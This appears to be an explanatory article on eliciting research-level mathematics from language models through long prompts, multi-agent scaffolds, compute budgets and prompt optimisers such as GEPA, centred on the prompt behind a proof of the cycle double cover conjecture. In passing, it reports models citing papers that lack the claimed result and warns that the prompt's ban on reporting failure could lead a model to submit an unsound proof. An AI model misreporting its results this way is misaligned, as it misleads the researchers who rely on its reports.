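# Long structured prompts and model-written prompts for drawing research-level work from frontier language models

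## Prompts, scaffolds and computing effort: what is being varied

A prompt is the text that a person or a program gives a language model before the model starts work. It contains the instructions, the problem and any supplied material, such as definitions, papers or work from an earlier attempt. Most prompts are a few lines long. A long structured prompt runs to several hundred words or more and has separate parts, typically a task, a test of success, instructions for the search and a rule for when to stop. A model-written prompt is one that a language model has drafted, rewritten or optimised, for its own use or another model's.

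Long and short prompts have both produced research mathematics. In July 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a statement about networks that dates from the 1970s. OpenAI released the prompt, which is roughly 700 words long, as *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. A few weeks earlier, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) had tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. One of these systems, the older OpenAI model GPT-5.5 Pro, was given a prompt of about 80 words plus the question, and expert referees gave its proof of the first problem a passing grade. Comparing the two cases can't show what the extra 600 words contributed, because the model, the problem, the number of agents and the money spent also differed.

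### What happens between prompt and answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a reasoning model to write out a long stretch of working, mostly hidden from the user, before it writes the answer. On the ten First Proof problems, GPT-5.5 Pro wrote about 470,000 tokens including its working, or about 47,000 per problem, for proofs limited to 12 pages each. The user controls the length of the working partly through a setting. Abouzaid and colleagues chose "xhigh", the highest that GPT-5.5 Pro offered. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduced a further setting, "max", that allows still more. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to the same model and get very different amounts of working.

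When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, writing a prompt mainly meant choosing a few solved problems to place before the new one, so that the model would continue the pattern. In 2022 researchers found that these examples helped more when they showed the working, and then that the phrase "let's think step by step" could draw out such working without any examples. By March 2024 METR (2024), an organisation that tests what models can do on their own, counted this chain-of-thought reasoning, along with a command line and some way of managing long tasks, as the least that a fair test should provide. Reasoning models, which arrived later that year, were trained to reason this way without being asked. The long prompts of 2026 instead cover matters such as how to divide the work and what does not count as a solution.

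### Scaffold and budget

An agent is a model that works over many steps with tools. It runs a program, reads the output and decides what to do next. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts and instructs. The scaffold is the program around these agents that controls which prompts a model gets, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. (Abouzaid and colleagues call it a "harness".) The simplest scaffold is a loop that feeds each result back to the model. A more elaborate one might have one copy of the model plan, another carry out the plan and a third review the work.

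The choice of scaffold can affect scores considerably. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on a fixed set of questions for general assistants, which call for web searches and file reading rather than research. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best scaffold beat the worst by 28 percentage points on the harder questions. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The weakest scaffold, a plain loop, also had a different set of tools, so the scaffold may not account for the whole gap. Starace also kept reasoning switched off throughout, and a separate planning step may help less when a model already plans in its hidden reasoning.

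The budget is the limit on the tokens, time, parallel runs and money an attempt may use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, held the scaffold and prompts fixed and allowed each attempt 5 to 30 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. That is ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. Most of the team work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, which summarises this line of research in *More compute, more capability*. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. No model finished one simulated cyberattack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. But on a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. In the cyber tests, models learned whether they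 had succeeded, feedback that an agent working on an open problem doesn't get.

Scaffolds tend to come with larger budgets. Two academic teams entered First Proof with scaffolds built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, the model that also ran alone with the 80-word prompt. The bare model cost $117 for all ten problems, while the scaffolds cost $3,186 and $4,799. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a scaffold can produce better mathematics than its base model, at a substantial price. But the $4,799 scaffold also wrote about 40 times as many tokens as the bare model, and the test was not designed to separate the effect of the scaffold's structure from that of the extra tokens in any improvement.

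### One document that changes all three

In the cycle double cover prompt, the text, the scaffold and the budget are hard to separate. The text states the problem and defines what counts as a complete solution. OpenAI also used the prompt as a scaffold, instructing a root agent to launch subagents in rounds, keep most of them unaware of the currently favoured approach, and have others attack each candidate proof. Another team might have written those rules in code. The prompt also sets a budget of up to 64 agents at once and at least eight hours before giving up. Running 64 agents for eight hours would use 512 agent-hours.

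The prompt is a poor guide to how much computing the run used, though. OpenAI's "ultra" setting runs four agents by default, so the software had to permit 64, and the published prompt doesn't include the software's limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model finished in just under an hour with 64 subagents, using at most an eighth of the agent-hours in the instructions.

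Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, described most of the prompt as "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort" in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. He was using "scaffolding" loosely, to mean text in the prompt. If he is right, the prompt worked mainly by making the model use more of the computation available to it, and a user might get the same effect by changing an effort setting or running the model in a loop. This is an expert's interpretation of one successful run, and there was no comparison run to test it.

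### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation means choosing the prompt, scaffold, tools and budget to get the best performance from a given model. The techniques in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompts that encourage a model to break up a task, access to a command line, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI reports that such methods can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would.

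The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could have done with better elicitation. Some causes are trivial. METR's examples are a bug that cuts off the end of the task instructions and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its tokens left. METR calls such failures spurious because a small fix removes them on nearly any task. A model that reasons wrongly about a difficult concept has a real limitation, or at least one with no obvious fix. Nobody observes the best possible elicitation, so the gap is always an estimate, and a failed attempt on an open problem sets only a lower bound on what the model can do.

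Readers often can't tell which configuration failed. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models state whether reasoning was on or off.

### What repeated attempts buy

The budget can produce a success with no improvement in the prompt at all. Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. All *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability that at least one succeeds, known as pass@k, is

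pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a prompt has a 2% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%.

If a better prompt doubles the chance of success per attempt to 4%, pass@k over 64 attempts rises to 92.7%. Running the old prompt 128 times gives 92.5%. When *p* is small, doubling the success rate and doubling the number of attempts have nearly the same effect, so a single reported proof could be the result of either.

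Real attempts are not independent in the way the formula requires, partly because nobody knows *p* for an open problem. Suppose 2% is the average of two equally likely cases. In one, the problem is within the model's reach and each attempt has a 4% chance of success; in the other, it is out of reach and the chance is zero. The probability that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is then 46%, not the 73% the formula gives, because every attempt fails if the problem is out of reach. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that if the chance of success varies between problems, using the average in the formula overstates the benefit of repetition.

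Attempts by one model also tend to resemble each other. *UpSkill* (2026) warns that identical prompts with fixed settings can produce strongly correlated attempts. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes how training that improves the first attempt often lowers pass@k, which researchers commonly attribute to less varied reasoning. Bay and Yearick, however, re-ran the logs of a small model on competition problems and found almost no correlation between separate runs on the same problem. Both findings can hold if the similarity is already reflected in *p*, the chance that a single run succeeds. Where the model's usual approach fails, *p* is close to zero, so the runs can be independent and still nearly all fail. Subagents in a team, by contrast, may read one another's results and follow the same false lead, so 64 subagents under one root agent are not equivalent to 64 separate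 attempts.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives a correct answer, but someone still has to recognise which answer is correct. Bay and Yearick analysed a set of competition problems with 256 attempts at each. A correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the model's most common answer was correct for only 45%.

### Research-level problems and how their solutions are checked

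A research-level problem is one whose solution is unknown, or known only to people who have not published it. The cycle double cover conjecture was unsolved. The First Proof problems had been solved, but their solutions were unpublished. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) asked for questions that had arisen in a mathematician's own work, so that a model could not look up the answer. The organisers dropped two candidates for the second batch after models found existing results that solved or nearly solved them.

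The label "research-level" covers a wide range of difficulty. One problem in the second *First Proof* batch took its authors a few hours, most of them spent trying to prove something false. Another took two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort. *First Proof* stresses that the label also leaves out much of research, including choosing the question and inventing the right definitions, which come before any proof.

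A program can mark an exam question whose answer is a number, but a proof needs a verifier that can follow the argument, whether a person, a model or a piece of software. For the second batch, 30 mathematicians graded 39 solutions, with at least two referees per solution. They found that the AI systems often wrote out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one, sometimes citing a paper that did not contain the claimed result. Models can check proofs far more cheaply, but *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that they miss many errors and flag some that don't exist.

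Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A person or a model translates the statement and the argument into Lean, and the software checks whether each step follows. Castelvecchi describes this as the safer strategy, though in May 2026 people could still write only a limited range of mathematics in Lean.

Lean certifies the statement as formalised. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) treats fidelity to the intended mathematics as a separate matter that needs its own evidence, and the cycle double cover conjecture shows why. The conjecture says that any network in which no single connection is the only link between two parts has a collection of loops that together use every connection exactly twice. No loop may use the same connection more than once. If the formalisation omits this condition and allows any walk that returns to its starting point,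 the statement becomes easy to prove. In a connected network, one can replace each connection with two parallel copies, and a theorem of Euler's then gives a single closed walk that uses every copy once, and so covers every original connection exactly twice. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the original conjecture would still be open.

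## Writing a long prompt for an open problem, part by part

The prompt that OpenAI used for the cycle double cover conjecture begins with definitions. OpenAI defines a cycle as a connected part of the network in which exactly two connections meet at every point, which rules out the easy variant where a walk can use a connection twice. The rest of the two-page prompt covers what counts as a solution, how to direct up to 64 agents, which errors to look for in their proofs and when to stop. Each part guards against a way a model can fail on an open problem, but several parts also carry risks.

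### The conjecture and its proof

A graph is a network of points, called vertices, joined by connections called edges. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles in which every edge appears exactly twice. For example, if four vertices A, B, C and D have an edge between every pair, the triangles ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD form a double cover. Each of the six edges lies in exactly two triangles, as AB does in ABC and ABD. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, gives a second cover of the same graph, made of the three cycles that pass through all four vertices.

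The list may contain a cycle more than once. Carmesin's *The cycle double cover theorem* gives the example of two triangles that share one vertex, whose only double cover lists each triangle twice. If two separate triangles are instead joined by a single edge, no double cover exists, because a cycle that crossed that edge would have no other way back. Such an edge is called a bridge, and the conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a double cover.

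The conjecture is older than the 1970s papers that stated it. *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) reproduces a 1987 letter in which the graph theorist Bill Tutte wrote that mathematicians had talked about the conjecture long before anyone thought of publishing it. Zhang estimates that it is at least 80 years old.

OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* needs about two pages of argument, which is very short for a problem of that age. It relies on the standard result that it is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs with exactly three edges at every vertex. In the 1970s Jaeger and Kilpatrick had independently shown that one can label each edge of a bridgeless graph with a string of three bits, never 000, so that the strings at each vertex add up to 000 (with 1 + 1 = 0). The new step replaces each string with a pair of strings,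 chosen so that any given string appears at each vertex twice or not at all. The edges whose pair contains a given string therefore form a collection of separate cycles, since either two of them or none meet at each vertex. Each edge has two strings, so it lies in exactly two of these collections.

Three symbols, P, Q and R, are enough for the four-vertex graph. AB and CD get the pair PQ, AC and BD get PR, and AD and BC get QR. This gives Oum's three cycles: the edges with a P form ABDC, those with a Q form ABCD, and those with an R form ACBD.

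Finding pairs that work at one vertex is easy, but the pairs chosen at the two ends of an edge may not match. The pairs at each vertex can be shifted by adding one fixed string to all of them. Finding shifts that make the two ends of every edge agree means solving a system of linear equations over bits, and the proof shows that this system always has a solution.

In July, The Decoder reported that mathematicians had yet to fully check the proof. Carmesin has since confirmed that it is correct and lists several independent versions in Lean: one by OpenAI, one of the core argument by Krystal Guo, and one by Carmesin with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur. Geelen (2026) rewrote the argument in three pages and calls the result a theorem in his title, *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026), a paper on how many such covers a graph has, also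 cites the proof.

### Stating the problem and what would solve it

The definitions and clarifications take up more than 100 words and are meant to stop a model from proving a slightly different statement. They settle small details that a model could get wrong in a proof: two vertices may have several edges between them, two parallel edges form a cycle of length two, the graph need not be connected, and a graph without edges has the empty list as its cover.

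Even a careful reader can confuse similar statements here. Oum explains that the proof implies eight *collections* of cycles are enough, one for each string of three bits, and each collection may contain many cycles. Scientific American instead reported that the proof covers any suitable graph with at most eight cycles. A graph with ten vertices and an edge between every pair needs at least nine, because nine edges meet at each vertex, a double cover uses each edge twice, and a cycle through the vertex accounts for only two of those 18 uses.

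Any mistake in the definitions passes to all 64 agents and to the agents that check the proofs. Testing the definitions on small graphs before starting the run takes little effort and can catch such mistakes. The four-vertex graph should have a cover, the two triangles with a shared vertex should have exactly one, and the two triangles with a bridge should have none.

The conditions for success come next. OpenAI restates the conjecture in full and rules out added assumptions, such as that every vertex has three edges or that the graph can be drawn without crossings. An auditor who read this too literally could have rejected the actual proof, which treats only graphs with three edges at every vertex and cites a theorem for the rest. OpenAI avoids this problem by accepting partial progress if it implies the full result.

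The prompt then lists results that do not count, including proofs for special classes of graph, covers that use some edges more or less than twice, reductions to another unproved conjecture, and computer checks up to a fixed size. The literature on the conjecture is full of such results, which a model could offer in place of a solution. For graphs that can be drawn without crossings, for example, the boundaries of the regions give a double cover. Another tempting route is to reduce the problem to the strong embedding conjecture, which says that any sufficiently connected graph can be drawn on some surface so that every region has a cycle as its boundary. Those cycles would form a double cover, since each edge borders two regions. But the strong embedding conjecture is also open for general graphs, so a model that took this route would still have a harder problem to solve.

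The drawback of the list is that it treats useful mathematics as worthless. Lai, Yu and Zhang had proved that if certain graphs with three edges at each vertex have a double cover, they have one with at most half as many cycles as vertices. Their result doesn't settle whether covers exist, but Oum notes that, now that the conjecture has been proved, the result confirms a separate conjecture Bondy made in 1980. Someone who runs a model on an open problem to advance the subject would probably want to see a result of this kind, even if it doesn't count as success.

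### Assuming that a proof exists

Between the conjecture and the success test, OpenAI tells the model to assume that a complete affirmative proof exists. This guards against the model refusing to try. Scientific American reports that many mathematicians have seen models use failed human attempts as a reason not to look for a new proof. The instruction is also a hint, because it reveals something about the answer.

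Humans do something similar. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told the magazine that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for difficulty. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, quoted in The Decoder, imagines a mathematician who tries the natural labelling, finds that the linear algebra fails, and gives up because they expected to fail. Bloom says the model doesn't get discouraged and keeps trying small variations.

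If the conjecture had been false, though, the same sentence would have set every agent looking for a proof that didn't exist. Open conjectures do sometimes turn out to be false. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem about points in the plane that Bloom compares with this result.

Whether to make the assumption is a bet, and a rough calculation shows what it depends on. Let *q* be the probability that the conjecture is true, *a* the chance that a single agent finds a proof if it is true, and *b* the chance that a single agent finds a counterexample if it is false. Suppose a share *s* of *n* agents work on the proof and the rest look for a counterexample. While the chances are small, the probability of settling the question is about

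*n* × [*s* × *q* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *q*) × *b*].

This is linear in *s*, so it is best to put every agent on the more promising side. If *q* is 0.9 and the two searches are equally hard, an even split lowers the chance of success by 44% compared with putting every agent on the proof. But the formula leaves out overlap between agents. Once additional agents on the proof mostly repeat each other's work, moving a few of them to the search for a counterexample lowers the chance of finding a proof only slightly.

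OpenAI's prompt was also inconsistent on this point. Its list of insufficient results includes counterexamples *without* a complete proof that no cover exists, which suggests that a counterexample with such a proof would be acceptable. But the stopping rule allows the model to return only with an affirmative proof, so an agent that found a genuine counterexample would have had no permitted way to report it.

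### Keeping 64 agents from having the same idea

OpenAI tells the root agent to begin with a varied set of approaches and forbids it to plan a fixed number of agents for each strategy. The prompt lists eleven kinds of approach, including algebraic viewpoints, flow formulations, embeddings and computational checks. Without such an instruction, 64 copies of one model might well all begin with the same idea.

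The list may also have helped more directly. A labelling of edges with values that balance at every vertex is called a flow, and the successful proof starts from a flow and continues with linear algebra. But flows were already an obvious place to look, since Zhang had published a book called *Integer Flows and Cycle Covers of Graphs* in 1997.

The root agent also has to keep a registry of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea rather than wording, and move agents away from a crowded group. The same idea can appear in quite different language. Geelen describes the central object of the proof as a colouring of edges with pairs of colours, while Oum assigns two-element sets of vectors, and the argument is the same. A registry grouped by wording would list these as two approaches. But the root agent has to understand the mathematics to recognise that they are the same, and if it misjudges,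 it may pull agents away from a route that was working.

In the early rounds, most agents should not know which approach the root agent currently favours. OpenAI says it is concerned that they would otherwise all settle on the same attractive but incomplete reduction. Keeping the agents apart means that one may spend its whole effort on a dead end that another has already explored. OpenAI limits this duplication by letting ideas spread between agents once each idea has developed far enough to show its weaknesses.

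The root agent is also instructed to mark a stalled route as blocked and return to it only if an agent proposes a materially new mechanism, invariant or construction. Such a route can look nearly finished because it lacks only one lemma, even though that lemma is as hard as the original problem. For example, the reduction to three edges per vertex makes the problem tidier but leaves the whole conjecture to be proved, since Oum shows that the conjecture is true in general if and only if it is true for a well-connected subclass of these graphs.

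This saves effort on hopeless routes, but it could also have kept the model from finding the proof. If Bloom is right that the natural labelling fails and a small variation works, a root agent might have blocked the route after the first failure and dismissed the variation as nothing new. OpenAI published the proof and the prompt but not a record of the run, so outsiders can't tell whether the model ever blocked this route, or whether it used the registry at all in a run of less than an hour.

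### Checking the proofs and rejecting vague reports

OpenAI assigns adversarial agents to check every candidate proof, as many staged workflows do. The distinctive part is the list of seven errors the agents should look for. Some are simple, such as a cover that uses an edge three times or a proof that fails for disconnected graphs. Another is circularity, where a proof relies on a statement equivalent to the conjecture.

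Others appear only when one works through the problem in detail. To reduce the graph to three edges per vertex, Oum takes a vertex with more than three, removes two of its edges, and joins their far ends with a new edge. If this creates a bridge, the smaller graph has no double cover, but a lemma of Fleischner's shows that one can always choose edges that avoid this. When Oum carries the cover back to the original graph, a cycle can become a closed route that passes through a vertex twice, which he has to split into cycles. The prompt's list includes both bridges created by reductions and closed routes mistaken for cycles.

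Naming a specific error gives a checking agent something definite to test, unlike a request to check carefully. But the list can only contain errors that its writer foresaw, and an auditor that is a copy of the same model may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote the proof. The prompt doesn't require a proof in Lean or a check by a different model. That was tolerable for a two-page argument that specialists could read in an afternoon, but it would be a serious omission for a hundred-page proof.

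Each agent must return concrete lemmas, constructions, equations or counterexamples. The root agent must reject status reports, vague optimism and any claim that an unproved "global compatibility statement" is routine. The quoted phrase quite closely describes the hard part of the eventual proof, which was making the pairs of strings agree across the whole graph. The referees of the second First Proof batch saw models rush the hardest step in other problems.

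The rule is less suited to the start of a search, because a half-formed idea has not yet led to a lemma. An agent pressed to deliver lemmas anyway can always produce trivial ones.

### When to stop, and what the model may look up

The stopping rules contain the clearest contradiction in the text. OpenAI tells the root agent that if no complete proof survives the audit, it should report the strongest result it has rigorously proved and the exact gap that remains. Two paragraphs later, OpenAI forbids it to return a partial result, a reduction or a missing lemma. The two instructions would be compatible if the ban lapsed after eight hours, but OpenAI doesn't say that it does.

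The contradiction did no harm in this run because the model found a proof. On most open problems it won't, and if it follows the ban, it has no acceptable way to report failure. It may continue until the software cuts it off, so that the user pays for a run with no result, or it may lower its standard and submit a proof that its own auditors should have rejected. Under the earlier instruction, to report the best rigorous result and the gap, the model would at least produce something a mathematician could use.

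The eight-hour minimum is meant to keep the model from giving up early with most of its budget unused. But OpenAI's wording, "returning or giving up", also covers a successful return, and the run took less than an hour. The run time comes from OpenAI. KOCPC's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Solves 50-Year Graph Theory Problem* (2026) traces the announcement to Ethan Knight, an OpenAI researcher who posted the proof and the prompt together on X.

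OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy in either document. The model may have sensibly treated the minimum as a rule for failed attempts, or it may have had no reliable clock. It could also have added up the agents' working time, in which case 64 agents would reach eight hours in under eight minutes. Scientific American suggested that the eight-hour instruction was perhaps the most important one. The instruction may have influenced how the model planned the work, but the success can't be due to eight hours of persistence, since the model didn't work that long.

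The last paragraph restricts web search to general background and standard theorems. The model must not search for a solution to the conjecture or search just to find out whether it is open, and it must not answer that the conjecture is open. This makes sense for a company that wants to show what its model can do, because a solution copied from the web wouldn't show that. But a researcher who simply wants the answer should want to know at once if someone has already found it.

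An instruction about searching doesn't guarantee that the agents will follow it, either. Bloom traces the main ideas of the proof to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, which OpenAI's paper doesn't cite. He assumes the earlier work was a big influence on the model, which he says usually starts by finding and reading all the related papers. Reading the 1983 paper might well have counted as permitted background. But the prompt doesn't include the one sentence needed to tell the agents to record what they read and cite what they used, so a reader of the proof can't tell what was new.

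### How much of the text is about effort

By a rough count, a third of the prompt's roughly 700 words state the problem and the conditions for solving it, and nearly half organise the agents and the checking. About 90 words, in six sentences, are only instructions to keep going. Sutherland's view that most of the prompt serves to make the model put in the effort is therefore correct only if effort includes organisation.

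Using six sentences to convey one message goes against OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, which recommends stating each instruction once. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests on coding agents, shorter system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%. OpenAI also says that users needn't ask the model's "pro" mode, which does additional work on each request, to think harder or produce several candidate answers.

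These tests used programming tasks, and OpenAI calls the figures directional. They may not carry over to an open problem, where stopping too soon is a bigger worry than wasting tokens. Still, they are a reason to doubt that the prompt's length made it work. OpenAI's guide recommends removing one group of instructions at a time and repeating the same test, but OpenAI has published no such comparison for this prompt.

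It is also unclear who wrote the prompt. The Decoder says humans wrote it but gives no source. In the proof paper, OpenAI credits the argument to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the write-up to its coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, and doesn't mention the prompt. Some of the wording looks like part of a template. The prompt opens with the label "Current task statement", and its ban on searching covers solutions to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", which is an odd phrase in a prompt for a single problem. If there was a template, OpenAI may also have used it on other problems without reporting the results. Bloom says the companies attack many open problems at once and report only the successes.

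No outside group appears to have published a rerun. A rerun would now be hard to interpret, because a model with web access could find the proof online, and newer models may have been trained on it.

### A researcher in the place of the root agent

Scientific American describes a very different use of the same system in an article on unclonable encryption, a method for producing encrypted messages that nobody can copy. A researcher named Ragavan gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a problem he had failed to solve a couple of years earlier. He had it work for two hours at a time, checking its progress after each session and redirecting it where necessary. After several rounds, it produced a proof he believed was sound.

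Ragavan himself decided which routes were blocked and when an argument was good enough, which OpenAI had delegated to the root agent. His earlier work on the problem made him a better judge of this than a checklist. An error could waste at most two hours before he saw it. But this arrangement requires an expert who is available all day, and it makes the result harder to credit to the model, since every redirection may have conveyed some mathematics. With OpenAI's prompt, an expert has to supply the definitions and the list of errors in advance, but nobody has to supervise the run.

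### A skeleton to adapt

The version below keeps the parts of OpenAI's prompt that have a clear purpose and states each once. It replaces the eight-hour minimum with a budget the software can measure, and it gives the model one honest way to report failure. It also permits a counterexample and asks for a record of sources. Nobody has tested it against the original or against a three-line prompt. The user fills in the words in capitals.

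> Problem: STATEMENT. Definitions: EVERY TERM, INCLUDING TRIVIAL AND EXTREME CASES. First apply the definitions to these examples, and stop if any answer differs from the one given: TWO OR THREE SMALL CASES WITH ANSWERS.
>
> Success: Return a full proof of the statement or a proven counterexample. The following are not solutions: KNOWN SPECIAL CASES, WEAKER VARIANTS, REDUCTIONS TO OPEN CONJECTURES, COMPUTER CHECKS OF FINITELY MANY CASES.
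>
> Direction: Work on the assumption that the statement is TRUE OR FALSE, but keep NUMBER agents on the opposite assumption.
>
> Search: Run up to NUMBER agents at once. Start them on different mathematical ideas and keep their work separate for the first NUMBER rounds. Keep a table with one row per idea, showing what the agents have proved, what is missing and which variations they have tried. If the missing step is as hard as the problem itself, mark the idea as blocked. Reopen it if an agent proposes a variation not in the table, however small.
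>
> Reports: Each agent returns precise statements with proofs, explicit constructions or counterexamples. It names the hardest step and writes it out in full. In the first round, an agent may instead return an idea and the first lemma it would need.
>
> Checking: Give each complete proof to NUMBER agents that had no part in writing it. They look for ERRORS TYPICAL OF THIS PROBLEM, unstated assumptions, circular reasoning, and cited theorems that do not contain what the proof needs. If a proof passes, write it in Lean as far as possible and list the steps that remain unchecked.
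>
> Sources: You may search for PERMITTED MATERIAL. Record everything you read and cite every work whose ideas you use. If you find an existing solution, stop and report it.
>
> Stopping: Stop when a solution passes the checks or when you have used BUDGET IN TOKENS. If the budget runs out first, state that the problem is unsolved, then give the strongest result you have proved and the exact gap that remains.

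## Letting a model write or improve the prompt

A researcher can ask a model to fill in a skeleton like this, or to write the whole prompt from a one-line request. This is one form of meta-prompting, the use of a model to write prompts. In other forms, a lead agent writes prompts for its subagents, a model leaves instructions for its own later sessions, or a program revises a prompt many times and keeps the versions that score best.

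In the tests so far, instructions that models wrote without feedback mostly failed to improve results and sometimes made them worse. Programs that scored each revision often did better, but there is rarely a way to score revisions for an open problem before someone has solved it.

### Four practices

A person can write a sentence or two, such as the statement of a conjecture, and have a model draft the rest of a long prompt. The person corrects the draft and gives it to a new session, which sees only the finished text. The draft can contain only what the person supplied and what the model already knew or guessed. It can still help, because a model may know a definition but fail to apply it unless the prompt spells it out. But the new session can't tell a guess in the draft from a fact the person supplied.

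A lead agent usually works without such a review. It divides the problem, writes a prompt for each subagent, reads the reports and writes the next round of prompts, as the root agent did in the cycle double cover run. A subagent may know nothing about the problem except what the lead agent wrote, so if the lead agent leaves out a condition, the subagent works on a different problem.

Models write notes for themselves because a new session starts with no memory of the last one. The model saves a file that might list what it tried, what failed and which commands work, and the scaffold gives this file to the next session. Two common formats for coding agents are AGENTS.md and skills. AGENTS.md is a file of instructions kept with a project's code. A skill is a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, which an agent can open when needed.

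Prompt optimisation relies on a score instead of a person's judgement. A program runs a prompt on tasks it can score, has a model revise it, and keeps the revision if the score rises. Early versions were APE (2022), in which a model proposed many instructions and a program picked the highest-scoring one, and OPRO (2023), which also gave the model the scores of earlier prompts.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

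Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser that several later studies use as the method to beat. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. The user supplies a starting prompt, a set of tasks that a program can score, and a limit on rollouts. A rollout is one run on one task, including the scoring. GEPA reserves some of the tasks for choosing between prompts and learns from the rest. It then takes these steps:

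1. Score the starting prompt on every selection task and put it in a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool.
3. Run it on three learning tasks. Save the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the scores and any feedback in words, such as an error message or a list of documents that the system failed to find.
4. Show all of this to a model, along with the current prompt, and ask for better instructions. The model has to infer a detailed description of the task, write down specialised facts that may not be available later, and include any general strategy that worked.
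5. Run the new prompt on the same three tasks. Discard it if the average score has not risen.
6. Otherwise, add it to the pool and score it on every selection task.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the rollouts run out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection tasks.

If a system has several prompts, such as one for writing search queries and one for summarising the results, GEPA revises them in turn.

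The rule for picking a prompt in step 2 keeps the pool varied. Suppose prompt A solves selection tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It keeps B because no other prompt solves task 4. It then chooses between A and B at random, weighted by the number of tasks on which each is best, so it picks A three-quarters of the time. A program that always revised the best prompt would never revise B, even if B contained an idea that A lacked. In a test on four benchmarks with a small open model, Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, while always revising the best prompt gave 6.1.

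### What the gains consist of

With the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score on six benchmarks from 53.0% to 65.2%. The largest gain, from 38.0% to 69.0%, came on questions that need several searches. But one of the starting prompts for this task was a single line that listed only the input and output fields. The optimised prompt explained the purpose of the second search and how to look for what the first had missed. Many people could have written a better starting prompt, so the gain overstates what GEPA would add to a careful human draft.

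*Reinforced Agent* (2026) applied GEPA to a stronger starting point, hand-written instructions for a model that reviews another model's use of tools. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.5% on one part of the test and from 87.6% to 90.4% on another, and the instructions became about 4.5 times as long.

The mathematical results are modest too. On AIME 2025, a contest for strong school students, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 49.3% to 59.3%. Each of the 30 questions was asked five times, so the gain is 15 more correct answers out of 150. GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's score from 27.3% to 32.0%. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, raised it to 38.0% but used 24,000 rollouts, compared with GEPA's 1,839.

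Some of the improvement in mathematics comes from how the answer is formatted rather than from better reasoning. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 85.2% to 90.8%, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0047). A hand-written prompt added 2.0 points, which could easily be chance. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the final answer and to give exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into exact matches with the answer key. A research proof has no answer key, so an optimiser would have to help in some other way.

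Optimisation can also make a prompt worse. In one setting in *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on new tasks, while the unoptimised starting prompt scored 62.4% and a fixed chain-of-thought prompt scored 70.0%. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) found that a simpler and cheaper optimiser matched GEPA with GPT-4.1 mini, with both averaging about 61%, though in a single run. That is four points below the average Agrawal and colleagues reported for GEPA on what appear to be the same six benchmarks.

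### Why a single open problem gives no score

Suppose someone runs GEPA on one open problem and gives 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. The starting prompt scores 0. The first revision also scores 0, so GEPA discards it in step 5 because the score has not risen. GEPA will discard every later revision too, good or bad, until one leads to a proof, when the problem is already solved and a better prompt for it is no longer useful.

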